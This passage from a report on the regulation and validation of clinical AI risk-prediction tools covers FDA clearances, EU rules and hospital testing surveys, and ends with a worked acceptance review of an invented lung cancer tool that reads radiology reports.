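| 65 and over | 0.68 | 0.64 | No |
| With breast implants | 0.73 | 0.63 | No |

A "no" does not prove that the tool is badly calibrated in that group. FDA lists small numbers, repeated testing and a real lack of effectiveness as possible explanations. Among women with implants, only 21 exams preceded a cancer, too few to show much about calibration either way.

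The results for Black patients are more worrying, because this group was large. The tool met its goals for them when the test included current cancers, but without those cancers the AUROC was 0.63 (interval 0.59 to 0.66). Black patients accounted for 37% of the test exams but about 6% of the training exams, although Clairity did not know the patient's race for 30% of the training exams.

The FDA required a specific warning about women with implants but not about the other groups, though the user manual must still include the subgroup results. Clairity analysed the five sites separately, but the summary's results tables do not give figures for each site, so a hospital cannot see how badly the tool did at the worst one.

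### Conditions for later tools

The classification order, FDA (2025), sets the special controls for software that predicts future breast cancer risk. The main requirements are:

- The test data must be independent of the training data and represent the intended patients and the range of data sources the tool will meet.
- The developer must fix the performance goals in advance and justify them clinically.
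- Tests must measure both discrimination and calibration, with calibration checked across the expected range of risks.
- The developer must report both measures by study site, demographic group and imaging system.
- The labelling must describe the test, its results and any patients for whom the tool may not work or has no validation.
- After release, the developer must monitor performance, look for the causes of any change and tell users how well the tool currently works.

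The order sets no minimum number of sites and does not require a trial showing that patients benefit. Clairity's main study was retrospective and did not test whether doctors made better decisions with the score.

Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) reports that a second company, DeepHealth, has since received 510(k) clearance for a tool that works on 3D mammograms. Authorisation does not determine whether insurers will pay for such tools. From January 2027, US doctors will have a temporary billing code for image-based breast cancer risk assessment, which will help track its use and collect evidence for later payment decisions.

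### Two clearances in 2026

The closest authorised product to the invented lung tool may be RevealAI-Lung, which the FDA (2026) cleared on January 30. It analyses a CT scan and scores lung nodules of 6 to 15 mm that doctors found by chance. Innolitics reports that the company, RevealDx, trained it on data from a national lung cancer screening trial and tested it on 675 patients from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, 276 of whom had cancer. The AUROC was above 0.8.

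In that test set, 41% of patients had cancer, compared with 3.6% within a year in the Danish study of new nodules, so the PPV would be much lower in ordinary practice.

RevealDx also had to show that the software helps radiologists. Ten radiologists assessed 108 cases, and their average AUROC was 0.538 without the score and 0.719 with it. The researchers had matched the cases by size, which probably explains why the unaided radiologists did little better than chance. The benefit could be smaller in normal work, where size is one of a radiologist's best clues.

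RevealDx's score runs from 0 to 1 and shows how closely a nodule resembles malignant nodules in the training data. It is not a probability of cancer, so RevealDx did not have to show that 20 in 100 patients with a score of 0.2 had cancer. A developer whose tool displays a 20% risk makes a stronger claim and needs evidence of calibration.

The approved use also closely matches the patients tested. Optellum's software, an older competitor, is not cleared for patients who had cancer in the previous five years because its validation data left them out. RevealDx included patients with recent cancer in its tests, and its clearance has no such exclusion.

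TumorSight Risk, which the FDA cleared in October 2026, uses MRI scans, pathology and clinical data to estimate how likely breast cancer is to return. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) describes a retrospective test at several centres on 2,138 patients, 183 of whom had a recurrence. After five years, 95.5% of the low-risk group and 89.6% of the high-risk group were free of recurrence.

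That difference is useful for comparing groups, but about nine in ten high-risk patients had no recurrence in five years. The high-risk group still had about twice the rate of recurrence after the researchers adjusted for clinical factors, so the score added information beyond those factors. OncLive does not give the number of centres or the source of the training data.

### What a report-based tool would probably face

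A text-only lung cancer tool does not fit easily into either of the device types described above. The type that includes RevealAI-Lung covers "image processing" devices. The type that FDA created for Allix5 is limited to breast cancer, although it covers tools that use "inputs derived from radiological images". A mammography report is arguably such an input, but FDA has not confirmed that reading. The lung tool's developers would probably have to submit a De Novo request unless they found another suitable device for comparison.

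The FDA would probably borrow much from the Allix5 controls for a tool that reads radiology reports, because both tools output the probability of a future cancer. It would have to adapt the parts about images. Developers might have to test the tool across different report templates, dictation systems and reporting styles instead of different scanners.

They might also have to show that the score is reproducible. Clairity replaced one image with another valid image from the same exam and measured how much the score changed. The equivalent for text would be to ask a second radiologist to report the same scan. If the score fell from 12% to 7% because the second radiologist wrote "possible" instead of "suggestive of", the patient would no longer be flagged even though the nodule was the same.

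FDA might also ask what a report-based tool adds to the radiologist's opinion, because the tool uses the radiologist's reading as input. The Allix5 software does not use that reading, although doctors consider its score after the radiologist has read the mammogram. The reasoning behind Clairity's 0.64 goal suggests that a lung tool should at least match existing nodule calculators, which use facts such as age, smoking and nodule size.

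### Recommendations for submissions and planned changes

FDA has also written general advice for developers of AI devices. Its status varies:

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Special controls for breast cancer risk software | May 2025 | Binding for that type of device |
| Recommendations on AI device submissions | January 2025 | Issued as a draft |
| Recommendations on change plans for AI devices | December 2024 | Issued as final guidance, not binding |
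| Discussion paper on generative AI devices | August 2026 | Neither draft nor final guidance |

FDA's draft on submissions is titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. FDA planned to finalise it in its 2026 financial year, so developers should check for a newer version before relying on the draft.

In the draft, FDA recommends that developers describe where their data came from and why the patients represent those the tool will be used for. Test data should be independent of training data, for example by coming from different clinical sites. Developers should report results for relevant subgroups, with confidence intervals, and explain the tool's limits in the labelling. FDA also suggests a plan for monitoring performance after release. These recommendations closely resemble what FDA required of Clairity.

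A developer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI tools, which often need retraining or local adjustment. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review planned changes in advance. FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised it to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

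A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For the invented lung tool, the developer could propose adjusting each new hospital's scores to match local cancer rates. The protocol might require at least 100 local cancers, a separate test on later patients, and observed cancers within 20% of the predicted number. If the adjusted version failed, the hospital would not receive it.

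This would make the kind of local tuning Epic used for its second sepsis model easier under FDA rules. But a plan cannot change the tool's purpose. The developer would probably need a new submission to add CT images or include patients with previous lung cancer.

### How many authorised devices had tests at several sites

Clairity's evidence is more extensive than much of what FDA accepted in earlier years. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined public summaries for 130 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020. The summaries for 93 devices did not report a test at more than one site. Of the 41 devices whose summaries gave a number of sites, four were tested at one site and eight at two. All but four of the 130 devices had only retrospective tests.

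A larger review by Windecker and colleagues (2025), *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered 903 devices. Only about 56% had a clinical performance study reported in their public summaries.

Both reviews measure what companies disclosed, not everything FDA saw. A company may have submitted results from ten hospitals and left the number out of its summary. But undisclosed evidence is little help to a hospital deciding whether to buy. The figures also cover many kinds of device, and a tool that measures the size of an organ may need evidence from fewer sites than one that predicts cancer.

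The record shows that authorisation alone is weak evidence of external validity. A hospital should look for the number of sites in the summary and ask the company for it if it is missing.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about software that produces outputs such as text. The FDA stresses that the paper does not set expectations for evidence in future submissions. The paper contains 26 questions, and the comment period ended on October 19.

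Under FDA's proposed framework, risk depends on how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes independence as a range from neutral information, through information that directs an action, to fully autonomous action.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example of purely informational output. The invented tool's 22% estimate would therefore rank low for independence. A flag for the doctor to refer the patient would rank higher, and software that booked the appointment itself would rank higher still. A wrong output could delay a cancer diagnosis in all three cases.

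The FDA compares its possible approach to testing with how doctors train and qualify. Developers would first test the software against benchmarks outside clinical care, then confirm that it works in clinical conditions. For a report-based tool, the benchmarks could include reports with missing sections, contradictory statements or unfamiliar templates. Developers could then confirm that the tool works for current patients at hospitals that supplied no training data.

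Developers have usually tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. FDA is considering a new approach because, for generative AI, "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for that, according to the paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

A report-based risk tool might not count as generative AI. If it uses a language model only to calculate a probability, its output is a single number, which developers can test with the usual measures, although its input is still free text, which can vary widely. A tool that also writes an explanation of the score would more clearly count as generative.

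The most important proposal for risk tools may be to accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring is stronger afterwards. This makes sense for software that drafts reports, because a radiologist can see many errors immediately. It is less suitable for a tool that predicts cancer over one or five years, because a hospital may have to wait that long to learn that the predictions were wrong.

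Another difficulty is that many tools will rely on another company's language model. FDA holds that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product. It asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in the underlying model, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model suppliers could voluntarily file information with FDA, which manufacturers could cite in their own submissions with the supplier's permission.

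The law firm Covington points out that FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to existing device classes. It also notes that the paper does not explain which generative tools are devices. Formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance later still.

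For now, regulators' decisions on individual tools may be the best guide to the evidence they ask for. FDA plans to identify devices that use large language models in a future update of its public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. That would make it easier to find the first authorised tools that read clinical text.

### Clinical evaluation and AI rules in the European Union

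In the EU, a commercial report-based risk tool would usually need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, the lower of the two medium-risk classes. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, which seems likely for a tool that can miss lung cancer.

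The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation and keep it up to date while the device is on the market. EU guidance divides the evidence for software into three parts:

| Part | Question for the invented tool |
|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Do the findings in a CT report really relate to the risk of lung cancer? |
| Technical performance | Does the software process reports correctly and reliably? |
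| Clinical performance | Do its scores predict cancer in the intended patients, under normal conditions of use? |

Published research could largely answer the first question, and an extraction test could help with the second. The third needs patients' outcomes, although the manufacturer can often use retrospective data. The evidence does not have to come from a fixed number of hospitals. The notified body decides whether it is sufficient for the patients and uses that the manufacturer claims, and the manufacturer normally has to collect more clinical data after release.

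The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. As far as the system's purpose requires, they must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where it will be used. For a report-based tool, that could include the language of the reports, local templates and the usual follow-up of nodules.

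If developers train and test a system on data that reflect its intended setting, Article 42 of the Act presumes that they have met the requirement to account for that setting in their data. A tool built from one hospital group's reports could therefore benefit from this presumption if only that group used it. The presumption doesn't cover other requirements, such as accuracy.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2, 2028 at the latest, so developers should confirm which date applies to them. Under the original text, a high-risk system on the market before August 2, 2026 must comply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed changes that would stop most high-risk duties from applying directly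 to medical devices.

### A file with one enterprise's data

None of these regimes automatically rejects evidence from a single health enterprise. Their likely response depends on where the developer intends the tool to be used:

| Regime | Use only within the enterprise | Sale to unrelated hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Possibly acceptable, with separate results from several of its hospitals | Probably a request for tests at outside sites |
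| FDA decision support policy, without device review | Clear disclosure of the data's source and limits | The same disclosure |
| EU device rules | Internal documentation if the in-house exemption applies | Doubts about whether the evidence covers the new patients |
| EU AI Act | Data that probably suit the setting, if the Act applies | Data that may not suit the new setting |

These are inferences from the rules and past decisions, not statements by the regulators. An FDA reviewer would probably object most to randomly splitting one archive into training and test sets. An enterprise with ten hospitals could considerably strengthen its case by keeping three out of training and reporting results for each. It could also limit the stated use to adults with nodules whose reports contain an impression section.

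Those steps might be enough for a tool used only within the enterprise. To sell it elsewhere, the developer would still need to show that its predicted risks remain accurate where other clinics decide who has a follow-up scan. The largest gap is in the second row of the table. If the tool never undergoes device review, the developer can sell it to hospitals across the United States after disclosing that it has no results from any of them, and the buyers have to decide whether that is good enough.

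## What hospitals, accreditors and clinicians ask for

When a risk tool reaches hospitals without FDA review, each hospital has to decide what evidence is enough. Most US hospitals that use predictive models report testing at least some of them on their own data. Much less is known about how good those tests are, and few binding rules require them.

### How many hospitals test their models

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals every year about their information technology, and the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) has funded the survey. In 2024, 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals replied, a response rate of 51%. ONC used the survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) to estimate that 71% of such hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66%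 in 2023. Part of the rise could come from a change in the answer options between the two years.

In the survey, "predictive AI" covers much more than clinical risk scores. Hospitals could count older statistical scores as well as machine learning, and 61% of users applied models to billing. The survey had no separate question about tools that read radiology reports.

Testing varied widely between hospitals. The table covers hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024. The rows for each type of hospital appear to include only hospitals that tested most or all of their models.

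| Hospitals | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Checked after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at least a few models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| All, most or all models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Using the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using other record vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

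Independent hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI (37%, compared with 86% of system members). Together, these figures imply that about 65% of system hospitals and 15% of independent ones used predictive models and tested most or all of them for accuracy.

The wording of ONC's survey question may make the results look better than they are. ONC asked what share of models someone had "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". A small hospital could therefore answer "all" if its parent system had tested every model at the main campus. Those results may not apply to the small hospital, since the Epic sepsis model's accuracy varied between hospitals in one network. The question listed sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, but not calibration. It also did not cover the number of patients in the test or whether the model passed.

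The person who knew most about the technology, typically the chief information officer, answered for each hospital, and 15% answered "don't know" when asked about testing models for accuracy. If ONC counted those answers in the total, as the percentages suggest, only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested no models. The larger problem may be that many hospitals don't know whether anyone has tested their models.

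Whether hospitals test a model locally also seems to be related to who built it. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record vendor, 52% used models from another company and 50% used models they had built. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes an analysis of the 2023 survey in which hospitals that reported local testing were more likely to have built their own models. They also tended to have higher profit margins and belong to health systems. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that fewer than half of the 2,425 hospitals in that analysis had tested their models for bias. Hospitals that can afford data scientists may do more building and more testing, but those that rely on other developers' evidence are still less likely to check it.

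Hospitals also tend to favour suppliers they already know. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* describes a 2025 survey of 233 health systems, in which 80% said existing vendors and their partners had a significant advantage over new ones. Nearly 70% of finance chiefs reported some governance structure for AI, up from 40% a year earlier. But only half of the respondents said they had enough resources to implement AI tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*.

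*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* analyses responses from 2,351 hospitals to the 2025 survey (a 55% response rate). If the finding in its title holds, hospital committees now have to assess text-writing tools as well as risk scores, probably with much the same staff. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept its AI questions in the latest questionnaire, so later rounds may show whether testing is catching up with adoption.

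### What clinicians want and what they do

Surveys of clinicians mostly cover AI in general, not risk scores that use radiology reports. Of the 1,183 physicians the American Medical Association surveyed in November 2024, 47% ranked stronger oversight as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust, and 88% considered a designated feedback channel important.

Interviews give a better idea of what clinicians want from a score. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to know which facts about the patient had led to a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement, and when the model was likely to be unreliable. Bergquist, Rolandsson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 people about trust in AI for radiology, most of whom had developed, introduced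 or used it. Their conditions for trust included reliability, transparency and quality checks. These studies show what clinicians care about, but they are too small to show how common each view is.

Clinicians who already use a tool may care less about explanations. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 clinicians who worked with a machine learning system for detecting sepsis. Many did not understand how it worked. They came to trust it through experience and because colleagues they respected endorsed it. Relying on experience is understandable with sepsis alerts, because clinicians often learn within a day or two whether an alert was right. A clinician who sees a one-year cancer risk gets no such feedback for months, so experience is a poor guide to whether the prediction can be trusted.

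Explanations of AI predictions may also protect patients less than clinicians expect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked for the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Ordinary AI predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points when the software also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray it had relied on. Deliberately biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without highlighting and 9.1 points with it, and the gap between those two figures could be due to chance. The highlighting could show that the software had relied on the wrong part of the X-ray, but clinicians usually did not use it to reject the software's answer.

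What clinicians ask for can differ from what they do. Physicians say they want a way to give feedback, but at Northwestern only 16.9% of doctors acknowledged the follow-up alerts. Hospitals also adopt tools without the proof they might be expected to demand, as hundreds did with Epic's first sepsis model. A hospital can reasonably use a survey of preferences to draw up its list of questions, but the survey can't establish which answers would make patients safer.

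### Which requirements are binding

Hospitals have several documents to follow, and most are voluntary.

| Document | Who it applies to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal disclosure rules for certified record software | Software developers | Yes, until December 28, 2026 |
| Civil rights rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals and others that receive federal health funding | Yes |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Health care organisations | No |
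| American College of Radiology documents and programmes | Radiology practices and hospitals | No |
| A purchase or licence agreement | Whoever signs it | Yes, by contract |

Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the developer, funding source, intended use, uses outside the tool's scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. People often call the resulting document a model card.

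ONC has finalised the removal of these requirements in its HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026. Nearly all of the rule takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hospitals that want to keep the existing model cards should copy them before then. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep reviewing how they do so.

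ONC kept this part of its plan but softened others, removing 14 of 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the civil rights rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers of model cards were the hospital committees that choose and oversee tools, not clinicians at the bedside.

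That objection is persuasive because a committee needs to know what outcome a model predicts and which patients its developers excluded, whether or not busy doctors read this information. Many tools in the record are also outside FDA's device review, and Nonalgorithmic argues that the civil rights rule is now the only federal minimum standard for them.

Even the old requirements called only for disclosure, not good results, so a developer could state that no external validation was available. They also left out tools that hospitals built, so HTI-5 changes little in law for the invented lung cancer tool, which another health enterprise built. The list of attributes is still a good basis for a contract. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that ONC intended the attributes to help organisations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective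 and safe. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the same information again with every model update.

The Section 1557 civil rights rule applies to the hospital that uses the tool, regardless of who built it or whether it is a medical device. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule also covers other health care providers and insurers, and prohibits them all from using patient care decision support tools to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and must reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*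 (2025) states that these obligations took effect on May 1, 2025.

A tool that reads whole radiology reports probably uses details such as age and sex, even if its developers never chose them as inputs. The history section may begin "64-year-old man", and other sections may mention a disability. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a tool without separate fields for race or age falls outside the rule.

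HHS has not required a specific test or set an acceptable difference between groups. When it judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it can consider the hospital's size and resources, what the developer disclosed about possible discrimination and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. A small hospital might therefore comply by asking for subgroup results and acting on them. The rule also does not require a tool to be accurate, so a score that is equally poor for everyone would raise no obvious problem.

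### Guidance from accreditors and radiologists

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, began working with the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in June 2025. The partners hoped to reach more than 80% of US health care organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). On September 17, they released their first guidance. Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*).

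The guidance's most relevant advice for a hospital considering a risk tool developed elsewhere is to ask how the supplier tested it and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the guidance also calls for policies on local validation and monitoring. But its recommendations are high-level so that organisations at any stage of adoption can use them. They do not set a minimum number of patients or an acceptable calibration error, so two hospitals could both follow them and run very different tests.

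Yoo, Ratican and colleagues stress in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is voluntary. The two organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme. Certification could influence hospitals considerably because they already deal with the Joint Commission over accreditation. Its value would depend on whether assessors examined the results of local tests or only checked that the hospital had a testing policy.

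Radiologists have more specific guidance. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a voluntary programme, ARCH-AI, that recognises facilities with good AI practices. To be recognised, a facility needs a governance group, an inventory of its AI tools, a careful selection process, staff training and continued monitoring. The facility also takes part in Assess-AI, a national registry that lets facilities compare how their tools perform. Another ACR programme, Transparent-AI, invites manufacturers to disclose details of their tools, such as the training data. The practice parameter from the ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) also calls for local acceptance testing.

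These programmes are for imaging AI, and one of their methods would not work well for a tool that reads reports. Assess-AI compares an imaging tool's output with the radiologist's report. This is sensible for software that looks for bleeding on a scan, but a tool that reads the report would tend to agree with it, so a risk tool needs to be checked against later diagnoses. The inventory, selection process and named governance group would still be useful, particularly if the IT department would otherwise bring in a text-only tool without radiologists knowing.

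Naming who is responsible may be the easiest improvement. ONC found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers can catch more problems, but each may assume that another is monitoring the tool. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends multidisciplinary oversight from an early stage, and a hospital can do this while still giving one person the authority to switch a tool off.

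### Independent assurance laboratories

Many hospitals cannot test a model well themselves. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed that public and private organisations set up a network of laboratories to do it for them. A developer would submit a model, a laboratory would test it on data the developer had not used, and hospitals could read the results before buying. Laboratories could also help monitor models in use. CHAI adopted the idea and drafted a scheme for certifying laboratories.

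For the invented lung cancer tool, the main benefit would be a larger number of cancer cases to test it on. If eight unrelated hospitals in a network each had 3,000 patients with new nodules, and 3.6% were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year, each hospital would have about 108 cases. The laboratory could then report sensitivity and calibration for each hospital, including the one where the tool performed worst. With federated evaluation, the radiology reports could stay at each hospital.

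The most common objection concerns conflicts of interest. Large technology companies and academic medical centres helped to establish CHAI. Such organisations also develop AI, so a laboratory at one of them might have to judge a competitor's product. Several Republican members of the House of Representatives raised this concern with FDA in 2024, and feared that established companies could use the laboratories to keep out smaller ones. Fees could also keep out smaller companies, even if every laboratory were fair. Public funding, published test methods and a ban on testing competitors' products would reduce these problems, but someone would have to pay for and enforce these measures.

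Supporters of local validation object that a laboratory's result is only another external test. If the laboratory's data came mainly from large academic hospitals, a small rural hospital would learn little about how the tool performs on its own patients. A certificate could do harm if hospitals used it as a reason to skip local checks. Each new version of the tool would also need another test.

These are good reasons not to make a laboratory's approval the only condition for use, but its results can still be useful. A small hospital with 18 nodule-related cancers a year would learn more from eight well-reported tests elsewhere, some at similar hospitals, than from its own sample alone. A large health system can do most of this work internally, so it needs a laboratory less.

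### An acceptance file for the lung cancer tool

Suppose an independent hospital finds lung nodules in 1,500 new patients a year, and another health enterprise offers it the invented lung cancer tool. The hospital runs the tool on reports from two past years for which it knows the one-year outcomes. Of the 3,000 patients, 108 had lung cancer within a year. The tool flags 360 patients, including 76 of the 108.

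The hospital's file might look like this:

| Item | What the file contains | Basis for asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Intended patients, users and excluded uses | Federal source attributes, FDA's fourth criterion | Complete |
| Legal status | The enterprise's written reasons why the tool can be used without FDA authorisation | FDA decision support guidance | Needs legal advice |
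| Training data | One enterprise's reports, with the definition of the outcome | Federal source attributes | Complete |
| Tests at other hospitals | None | Federal source attributes | Missing |
| Local accuracy | Sensitivity 70%, PPV 21% | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Slightly below the enterprise's results |
| Local calibration | 150 cancers predicted, 108 observed | ACR's advice on local acceptance testing | Needs adjustment |
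| Results by patient group | Sensitivity 60% in Black patients, 74% in others | 45 CFR 92.210 | Unclear |
| Explanation | The findings that most raised the score | Interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues | Present |
| Responsibility | One named physician who can switch the tool off | ONC's data on shared accountability | Agreed |
| Feedback | A button for reporting errors, and a log of overruled scores | American Medical Association survey | Agreed |
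| Updates | Notice and new test results before any change | Nonalgorithmic's advice on contracts | In the contract |
| Benefit to patients | No trial | Physicians' wish for stronger oversight | Missing |

The calibration result is the clearest problem. The tool predicted 150 cancers and 108 were observed, a ratio of 0.72 with a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the tool overestimates risk by the same proportion at every level, a patient with a score of 10% has a real risk of about 7%. The enterprise could adjust the scores using the first year's patients and the hospital could test them on the second year's, but the test would include only about 54 cancers. Even if the observed and predicted numbers matched exactly, the 95% interval for their ratio would run from about 0.77 to 1.31.

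The difference between patient groups is harder to interpret. The tool caught 18 of 30 cancers in Black patients and 58 of 78 in all other patients. Sensitivity was about 14 percentage points lower in Black patients, but the interval runs from 34 points lower to 6 points higher. The hospital should not record this as a pass. It could ask the enterprise to run the same comparison in its much larger archive, and meanwhile have a clinician review Black patients' unflagged reports. A written record of both steps would be useful evidence of reasonable efforts under the civil rights rule.

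The hospital also has to decide whether its lung clinic can handle the extra patients. At the current threshold, the tool would flag 180 patients a year, about 142 of whom would not be diagnosed with cancer within the year. Many may already have follow-up planned. Before agreeing to more appointments, the clinic should count how many of the 76 correctly flagged patients had radiologists' reports that already recommended prompt investigation. If nearly all did, the tool would add little, and software that tracks missed follow-up might help more.

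The log of overruled scores should record what the clinician did and why. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot that uses AI to assess requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Nobody could have calculated how often the review changed the answer without records of both decisions. For the lung tool, the log would show whether doctors were ignoring the flags or, more dangerously, cancelling recommended scans because of low scores.

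On this evidence, the hospital has good reason to adjust the scores and start a silent trial, but not to rely on the tool. If the trial goes well, the hospital could show clinicians the flags but forbid them to cancel a recommended scan because of a low score. The contract should set a date for reviewing the two missing items. With about 54 cancers a year, the hospital would need nearly two more years of patients, then another year of follow-up, to judge the adjusted scores on 100 new cancers.
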